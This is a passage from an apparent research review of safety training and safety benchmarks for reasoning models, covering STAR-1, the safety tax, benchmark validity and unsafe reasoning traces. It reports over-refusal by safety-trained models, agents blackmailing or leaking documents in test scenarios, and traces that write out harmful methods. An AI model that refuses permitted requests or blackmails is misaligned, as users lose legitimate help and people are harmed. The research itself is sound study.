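These results support a modest form of the view. Training on some reasoning about safety worked much better than training on refusals without reasoning, and it reduced accuracy less. But long reasoning was no better than a short check against a list. Recognising a harmful request does not seem to require the extended thought that a hard mathematics problem does, at least for requests as plainly harmful as these.

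### STAR-1

Wang, Tu and colleagues came closer to an open version of deliberative alignment in *STAR-1* (2026). They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, removed duplicates to leave about 41,000, and sorted these into eight categories. They wrote a policy for each category, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. R1 then answered each request with the relevant policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning, and the team kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. They cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of categories and sources.

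They trained five models distilled from R1 on this set and tested each before and after, using four sets of harmful requests and five reasoning tests:

| Parameters | Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
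| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, the safe rate rose by 40 points and reasoning accuracy fell by about one. The trained models were also safer than ordinary chat models of the same family and size. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model did better on both measures than the chat model, which had a safe rate of 88.0% and a reasoning accuracy of 51.2%. Most of the safety difference came from WildJailbreak, where the chat model scored 69.6% and the reasoning model 93.6%. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models learned more from this data than chat models did, and that chat models were more likely to lose other abilities. This is some of the best evidence for the view because it suggests that a model must already be able to reason to benefit much from safety reasoning.

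None of those tests contains harmless requests, so they can't detect over-refusal. *SAVeR²*, by another team (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested a model trained on STAR-1 with three sets of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals. The model refused 35% of them, compared with about 5% for the untrained model and 2% for one trained on SafeChain.

### The safety tax

The main objection to the view is that safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had already found that training chat models on human feedback could weaken translation, reading comprehension and question answering, a loss they called the alignment tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training weakens reasoning models in a similar way.

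They modelled development as two stages, reasoning training followed by safety training. For the first stage they downloaded three finished reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen chat model. For the second they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, passing through the set five times. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed trace and an immediate refusal. The other was a sample of harmful requests from SafeChain, with long traces. They measured reasoning on the AIME, GPQA and MATH-500, and safety on 1,000 unseen harmful questions, with a guardrail model as the judge. The results for s1.1-32B, their main model, were:

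| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it was built from. Training on SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, and they dispute Jiang and colleagues' finding that SafeChain preserves reasoning.

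The trade-off looks less regular in the other two models. After SafeChain training, the R1-distilled model's GPQA score fell by only one point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B's score fell by eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model that became safer therefore lost less reasoning performance, the opposite of what we would expect if greater safety gains required greater reasoning losses. Huang and colleagues suggest that the R1-distilled model lost little because the SafeChain traces, which another R1 model had written, resembled its own.

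### Rewriting the data in the model's own style

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed up this suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They hypothesized that safety data damages reasoning mainly because another model wrote it, and that learning to imitate unfamiliar text moves a model away from the style of writing it relies on to solve problems.

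Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, is simple. They give the model each trace from a safety set and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words, then do the same with the answer. If the new version is too long, or comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original. They then fine-tune the model on the rewritten set exactly as they would have on the original. They tested this on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, a set whose traces assess harm in a fixed sequence:

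| Training data | Average reasoning accuracy | Average safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

After training on the original direct refusals, the model scored 25.8% on GPQA, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Rewriting the data recovered three-quarters of the lost accuracy. The recovery was much smaller for STAR-1, and even with the best rewritten set, the model scored nine points lower than before training. Rewriting also reduced safety, which the averages only partly show. Rewriting the direct refusals lowered the safe rate on WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%, and from 91.6% to 82.0% in a repeat with the 32-billion-parameter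 version.

Two further experiments support the hypothesis. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its earlier ones and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, yet it scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so such results may vary a lot between runs. The results are also correlations, and a model that has learned to stop after one fixed sentence of thought will write answers unlike its earlier ones and get problems wrong regardless of who wrote its training data.

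The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, probably matters too. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning score by 17 points here, but lowered R1-7B's by only three in Wang and colleagues' own tests. The models and reasoning tests differed, but Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues used the same high rate. When Zhang and colleagues varied the rate on R1-7B, they got the best balance of safety and reasoning at a tenth of that value, and higher rates made both worse. The largest reasoning losses in this literature may therefore reflect high learning rates as much as any conflict between safety and reasoning.

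Xie and colleagues also found that a model can learn to refuse from very little data. Training s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples raised its average safe rate from 38.3% to 98.2%. They take this as a sign that the model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. But the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered fell from 100% to 30.2%, so much of what it learned was to refuse whether or not a request was harmful.

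### Preventing the conflict during training

*SAVeR²* replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues first fine-tune a model on responses to 100 STAR-1 prompts, so that it starts assessing safety in its traces. GPT-4o then scores the model's responses to harmful requests on four points: whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer offers any constructive help. The model trains on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks at the same time.

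Their definition of the safety tax makes it something to measure. If J(θ₀) is the model's average reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the tax is:

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

If reasoning holds steady or improves after safety training, the tax is zero. The 2025 survey instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to the question of whether safety training harms reasoning.

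To keep the tax low, Sun and colleagues compare two gradients at each training step. A gradient is a list of numbers that determines how a training step changes the model's weights. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is zero or positive, the safety update does not work against reasoning, and they leave it alone. If it is negative, they remove the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

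g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The inner product of g̃_s and g_r is zero, so a very small safety step no longer lowers the reasoning score. Real training steps are larger, and Sun and colleagues prove only that the total loss stays below a limit that grows with the squares of the step sizes. The guarantee also covers only the reasoning tasks used in training, not every ability a user might care about.

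They tested the method on models ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to the full R1, which has 671 billion. For R1-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average performance on five general tests fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models improved slightly on the general tests. For the full R1, the share of safe responses to a set of risky requests rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

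These are strong results, but the claim that the method eliminates the tax goes too far. R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, although gains on other tests mostly offset this loss in the average. Removing the gradient correction lowered the LiveCodeBench score by only about one more point and the MATH-500 score by two and a half. Explicit reasoning about safety helped make the model safer, but directly penalising harmful output helped more. R1-7B's safe rate on WildJailbreak was 98.4% with the full method, 89.6% without the reward for assessing safety in the trace, and 66.4% without the reward for harmless content.

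### Why both scores must come from the same checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Each version in the tables above is a different checkpoint, and safety training can move its two scores in opposite directions. In the SafeChain experiment, the highest StrongREJECT score was 95.2% and the highest LiveCodeBench score was 39.6%, but no single model achieved both. A developer who quoted these scores together would overstate how well any one checkpoint performs.

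Testing the same checkpoint on one reasoning test is not enough either. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on refusals with no reasoning trace, its attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, and it refused only 4% of harmless requests. Its AIME score did not change, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

Over-refusal should be reported alongside safety and general ability, as the *SAVeR²* results illustrate. Sun and colleagues trained R1-7B with and without an extra stage that rewards it for answering harmless requests. The model refused 22.3% of harmless requests with this stage and 47.7% without it. The safety scores in their main comparison match those of the version without the stage, so the model that scored 92.8% for safety and 64.8% on the general tests appears to refuse nearly half of these harmless requests. A developer would be more likely to release the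 version that refuses less, but its safe rate on WildJailbreak is lower, at 95.6%, and the comparison of general abilities does not include it.

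## The view that safety scores partly measure something else

The view that safety has fallen behind reasoning and the view that reasoning can improve safety both rely on differences between safety scores, such as the gaps between R1 and o3-mini or between o1 and GPT-4o. Critics reply that hardly anyone has checked whether such tests measure safety. No existing safety benchmark is trusted enough to serve as a standard for checking new ones.

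The dispute is about construct validity, or how well a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A model trained to reason may solve harder problems, read instructions more carefully, write more, and become more or less willing to refuse. If any of these changes affects a safety score, the score can rise or fall while the model's safety stays the same. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found recurring gaps between the behaviour tested and the claims about risk that people base on the results. A review of test designs can show only that a score might measure something else. Other researchers have looked for the problem in the scores themselves, by giving many models many tests and checking which scores rise and fall together.

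### Correlation with general ability

In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), published a few months before o1 appeared, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks simply track general ability. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and general knowledge. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. Each model's position along it is its capabilities score:

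Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. The last step was to compare these scores with the same models' results on each safety benchmark:

Capabilities correlation = corr_models(capabilities score, safety benchmark score)

The correlation is Spearman's, which uses only the models' ranks on the two measures. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1, or 100%, for identical orders. Ren and colleagues first reversed safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

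| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Doctoral-level science | 77.7% |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | Resisting misuse | −31.4% |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by a model | Resisting misuse | −42.8% |
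| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The ability benchmarks in the study correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like ability tests, and a model can improve on either by knowing more. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training.

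GPQA is on the list because researchers have used its questions to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. DeepSeek-AI used the same questions to measure R1's reasoning. A developer could therefore report the same gain on GPQA as progress in reasoning or in safety.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. If c is the stated confidence and p(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

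Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second part shrinks as the model gets more answers right, whether or not its confidence becomes better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a metric based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Ren and colleagues add that the Brier score may still be fair for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

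A low correlation shows only that something other than general ability drives a benchmark's score. Ren and colleagues stress that it does not show the benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and a model earns a higher safety score by getting more questions wrong. The score's correlation with capability is −87.5%, which is even stronger than that of ETHICS but in the opposite direction. Developers cannot use WMDP for safetywashing, because making a model more capable does not raise its score. However, a weak model still scores well because it knows little.

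A good safety test can also correlate highly with ability. If more capable models really are more truthful, then a good test of truthfulness will correlate with ability. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will not shrink as models improve. But a correlation across models cannot show whether the test measures the wrong property or the right property improves with ability.

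The jailbreak results matter most for the dispute about reasoning models, because much of the evidence on both sides comes from tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so general ability does not explain why some chat models resisted them better than others. The main criticism in *Safetywashing* therefore does not apply to jailbreak tests.

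### Whether tests of the same property agree

Psychologists face a similar problem when they have no perfect measure of a trait such as anxiety. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed judging a new test by comparing it with other tests. A new anxiety test should agree with other anxiety tests (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other things, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). They also warned that two questionnaires may agree merely because both are questionnaires, so researchers should check whether the shared method explains the agreement.

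In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored hardly better than the median one, and four whose scores depended too much on whether models followed the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed the rank correlation between the models' scores.

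Among the ability tests, reasoning tests agreed with one another, but they agreed just as well with knowledge tests, so the two kinds of test did not seem to measure different properties. The average correlation between tests of the same property was 0.29 lower for safety than for ability. Among tests of refusal, of bias and of the ability to detect unsafe text, many pairs had correlations near zero or negative, so two developers could each report a "refusal" score and rank the same models quite differently.

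The older models in the panel do not explain this result. When Desai and colleagues split their panel by release date, the gap between ability and safety tests was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

The method of testing is part of the explanation. The team tried to predict how well each pair of benchmarks would agree from whether they tested the same property and whether they used the same scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a property (0.275 against 0.138). When the team grouped formats only by whether a language model was the judge, sharing a format had an effect of 0.526 and sharing a property had no positive effect. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like multiple-choice tests of other properties did than like refusal tests with written answers did. The influence of format would be a problem even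 if every judge were accurate.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how better reasoning could be mistaken for better safety. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by a margin of 0.15. Yet it was the only bias benchmark among the 56 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

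Earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest that BBQ scores reflect ability mostly because of the unambiguous questions, where the passage settles the answer. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with ability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous questions. Developers would avoid much of this problem by reporting scores on the ambiguous questions separately.

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof that the tests are bad. Doctors score a newborn's health by adding up five signs, which need not correlate for the total to be useful. Safety may be similar, since a model can resist jailbreaks and still mishandle private information. Some safety tests also did well when examined. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, agreed far more with other over-refusal tests than with any group of ability tests. But if safety has many parts, anyone who claims that reasoning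 models are "less safe" needs to say which part they mean and which test they relied on.

That could also help explain why Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer than DeepSeek-V3 on some tests and less safe on others.

### Item response theory

Comparing total scores treats every request as equally informative, though some requests fool nearly every model and others fool almost none. Item response theory, which education researchers developed for examinations, estimates the properties of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model m passes item j is:

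P(pass) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θₘ is the model's ability, which here means its tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. The item's difficulty, bⱼ, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, aⱼ, sets how sharply that chance changes around the difficulty. For example, a model of ability 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 73% of the time if the item's discrimination is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. A model of ability −1 passes 27% and 5% of the time, respectively. The item with a discrimination of 3 therefore separates the two models much better.

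An item's information about a model is aⱼ²P(1 − P), which is close to zero when nearly all models pass the item or nearly all fail it. Many safety benchmarks are full of such items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on 1,000 items from a red-teaming collection made by Anthropic. The item response estimates of these 67 models' ability still ranged widely, from 1.19 to 6.06. But a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000 and a score of 99.9% means one, so the ranking among the top models depends on very few failures.

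Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used the method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026) to examine what eight benchmarks have in common. They collected responses from up to 192 models to 5,255 items and fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations.

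A single trait explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data badly. Two traits explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The team adopted the three-trait solution and named the traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard running the opposite way | Language models as judges |
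| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for fixed phrases |

The factor names need some caution because Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench, both collections of harmful requests, are not grouped with the other refusal tests. The groups also match the scoring methods exactly. Since Desai and colleagues found that scoring format can predict agreement better than the property being tested, the second and third factors may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of a statistical pattern. They also say that they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three, and one of their checks on the individual items favoured two. All of the checks rejected a single safety trait.

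The most important result is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The scoring method cannot explain this, because the benchmarks involved all used language models as judges. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern, with an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal scores.

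Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relation in their 21 models. The two later panels deserve more weight because they are larger and draw on more benchmarks, but they use different requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that are especially hard for models to tell from harmful ones, which may make a trade-off easier to see. The relation also seems to be weakening. In Desai and colleagues' data, it was −0.51 for models from before October 2024 and −0.30 for newer ones.

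If refusal tests mainly measure strictness, some safety training successes look less impressive. Training on STAR-1 data, for example, made models' safe rates much higher, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. They had become stricter, and the safe rate alone cannot show how much else they had learned. This argument does not apply to o1, which was safer than GPT-4o on text and also refused fewer harmless requests.

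Averaging across benchmarks hides this trade-off, because scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard tend to move in opposite directions. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.10. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score, since choosing weights means judging how bad each kind of failure is.

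### An audit of agent-safety tests

An agent is a model that can act, for instance by sending email or running code. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues (not the group that made STAR-1) audited four benchmarks for agents to find out whether a developer choosing between models could use one score in place of another. In R-Judge, the tested model labels stored records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its tools' output. AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent will complete. The fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had usable results for only five models, too few for any conclusion.

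R-Judge's headline metric is F1, and a model can score well on it without reading the records. Suppose that a share π of N records is unsafe, and that a model answers "unsafe" every time. It labels all πN unsafe records correctly and gets the other (1 − π)N wrong. Then:

Precision = πN / N = π

Recall = πN / πN = 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 0.690. Of the 21 real models with valid results, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The reasoning model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

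Statisticians have long known that F1 can give a high score to a classifier that labels every record unsafe. That score is 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records, so it rises with π and reaches 0.947 when 90% of records are unsafe. The same formula applies to the F1 scores that some researchers use for refusal, where it gives the score of a model that refuses everything and π is the share of harmful requests. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and on unsafe records, gives a classifier that labels everything unsafe 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

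The choice of metric also changed how closely R-Judge scores seemed to follow general ability. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records recognised as safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

The three benchmarks with enough data ranked the same 18 models very differently. Some of the scores were as follows, with 1 as the safest possible:

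| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, harmful work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, but it was the worst at recognising safe records. Wang and colleagues do not think such disagreement discredits any of the benchmarks, which test different behaviour. However, a developer cannot treat the results of any one benchmark as a ranking by safety.

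The team's early data on only seven models seemed to show a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The team then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models moved it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

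Some comparisons of reasoning models, including those by Zhou and colleagues and by the developers of A.X K2, cover fewer than seven models. Each can be reliable about the models it covers, but anyone who infers a general relation between reasoning and safety from so few takes the same risk that Wang and colleagues took with their first seven.

The audit also produced some of the best evidence that safety tests measure something real. Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 StrongREJECT requests under three kinds of jailbreak and compared the results with AgentHarm scores. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests involve harmful requests, so some agreement was likely, but knowledge does not explain it. In a panel of 21 models, the combined MMLU and GPQA score had almost no correlation with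 safety under jailbreaks (0.08), though the correlation rose to 0.34 when the team expanded the panel to 41 by adding newer models.

Models with similar knowledge can also behave very differently. In fictional scenarios that tempted an agent to blackmail someone or leak documents, o3-mini avoided both in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, although the three had similar knowledge scores. Safety scores therefore don't measure ability alone. The better-supported view is that each score measures some mixture of willingness to help with harm, general strictness, ability and test format, and that the mixture differs between benchmarks.

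### How many of these models reason

The critics' own evidence has a similar weakness when they apply it to reasoning models, because it comes mostly from ordinary chat models.

| Study | Models | Reasoning models | Length of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | None, as the study predates o1 | Not an issue for these models |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 5, plus a few that can reason or answer directly | At most 200 tokens on refusal tests and 5 on multiple choice |
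| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192, with 134 in the factor analysis | Some, including o3-mini and o4-mini, but the list does not mark them | At most 1,024 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 in the main comparison | 1 (o3-mini) | Some newer models dropped over long or truncated output |

The length limits could affect safety scores considerably. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a limit of 1,024 would cut such a trace off before the final answer began. A search for refusal phrases would find none and count the unfinished response as unsafe, while a judge looking for harmful detail might find none and count it as safe. Two benchmarks could then score the same response differently and appear to measure different traits.

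Readers cannot tell how often this happened, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the limit or whether it covered the reasoning trace as well as the answer. A quick refusal would fit easily, so the limit would mainly affect models that reasoned at length. Desai and colleagues set much lower limits, but they re-collected answers that could not be scored until these made up fewer than 10% of a model's answers on each benchmark. This helps more with multiple-choice tests, where a missing answer is obvious, than with refusal tests, where a judge can label an incomplete response.

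The loss of reasoning models is more visible in the study by Wang and colleagues. They left DeepSeek-R1 out of their comparisons with general ability because its long answers to GPQA were unstable. When they added models from 2026, they dropped Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models, which gave usable answers to fewer than half of the ability questions or wrote endless traces. They left MiniMax-M3 out of one test because its output was cut short. GPT-5 gave a valid verdict on only 20.1% of the R-Judge records. The team excluded models based on whether their output was usable, not on how safe they looked, but this removed several of the models that the dispute is about.

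Because of these gaps, particular figures such as the 77% or the −0.42 may not hold for models that reason at length. The gaps do not make the criticized scores more trustworthy, since a test that nobody has validated for chat models is no better validated for reasoning models.

This criticism is strongest when the models compared come from different developers, as with R1 and o3-mini, because they can differ in ability, strictness and style at the same time. It is weaker when researchers test one model in two conditions, as Latif and colleagues did by switching Qwen3's reasoning trace off and on. A change in strictness could still explain the rise in unsafe answers they found. To tell whether the model had become less cautious in general or worse at recognising harm, researchers would need to test it on a matching set of harmless requests in both conditions.

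## Whether unsafe reasoning counts when the answer is safe

A reasoning model can write harmful detail in its trace, identify the problem and then refuse. A judge will label this response safe if it reads only the final answer, but unsafe if it also reads the trace. Researchers disagree about which label is right, and the choice can change a safe rate by more than 20 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues count harmful detail in a reasoning trace as a leak even when the answer is safe, because a malicious user who can read the trace can use that detail. Jiang and colleagues add that unsafe traces tend to precede unsafe answers, so they are also a warning sign. Others argue that harm occurs only when something reaches a user or the outside world. They also worry that a safety score for traces gives developers a reason to train models to tidy them, which would make the traces less useful for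 catching misbehaviour.

These arguments need different evidence. To judge whether a trace leaks harmful content, evaluators need to know what it contains and who can read it. They can treat a trace as a warning sign only to the extent that it predicts the model's later behavior.

### How often the trace and the answer disagree

Jiang and colleagues collected responses to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak from the seven models in the R1 family, split each response into trace and answer, and used Llama Guard to classify each part separately. The table gives the share of all responses in each group.

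| Trace and answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

How often an unsafe answer follows each kind of trace can be worked out from these shares. For StrongREJECT:

P(unsafe answer | unsafe trace) = 34.8 / (34.8 + 22.4) ≈ 61%

P(unsafe answer | safe trace) = 1.7 / (1.7 + 41.1) ≈ 4%

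The same calculation for WildJailbreak gives 82% and 12%. On both sets, an unsafe trace therefore makes an unsafe answer much more likely, but doesn't guarantee one. On the plain requests of StrongREJECT, the models still gave a safe answer after about two in five unsafe traces. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reflection and error correction, as people who hope reasoning will make models safer would expect. The models recovered less often on jailbreaks, perhaps because the harm in a disguised request is harder to notice.

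Counting unsafe reasoning changes which dataset looks harder. Judged on answers alone, the R1 family was safer on StrongREJECT (63.5%) than on WildJailbreak (57.1%). If the reasoning must also be safe, the order reverses, with 41.1% on StrongREJECT and 49.0% on WildJailbreak.

Some of the link between the safety of traces and the safety of answers may come from pooling the models. The smallest R1 models are often unsafe in both and the full R1 is often safe in both, so the pooled figures would show a link even if trace safety didn't predict answer safety within any one model. Llama Guard's mistakes also affect the counts, and guardrail models are less reliable on traces than on answers. Still, the figures are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' observation that the R1 models usually act on the conclusions in their traces.

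Zhou and colleagues also scored the two parts separately, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are safe rates in per cent:

| Test | R1-70B, answer | R1-70B, trace | R1, answer | R1, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Misuse of a code tool | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.7 | 15.3 | 33.2 | 18.9 |

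The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons, by between 2 and 14 points. But the gap between the averages understates how often the trace and answer labels differ, because responses with a safe trace and an unsafe answer offset some of those with an unsafe trace and a safe answer. In Jiang and colleagues' WildJailbreak data, the traces were only 1.6 points less safe than the answers, although the two labels differed in 14.6% of responses. Testers need the full cross-tabulation to see how often safe answers follow unsafe traces.

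### What a trace can leak

Zhou and colleagues read the responses in which only the trace was unsafe and found two main kinds. In the more serious kind, R1 generated methods that would help with the request, identified the request as illegal near the end, and refused. In the milder kind, the model identified the risk early and looked for a safer way to help, but included some general information in the process. A judge that can label a trace only safe or unsafe will give both kinds the same label. It may also penalise a model for restating a harmful request to assess it, as o1 did with the ciphered request in OpenAI's example.

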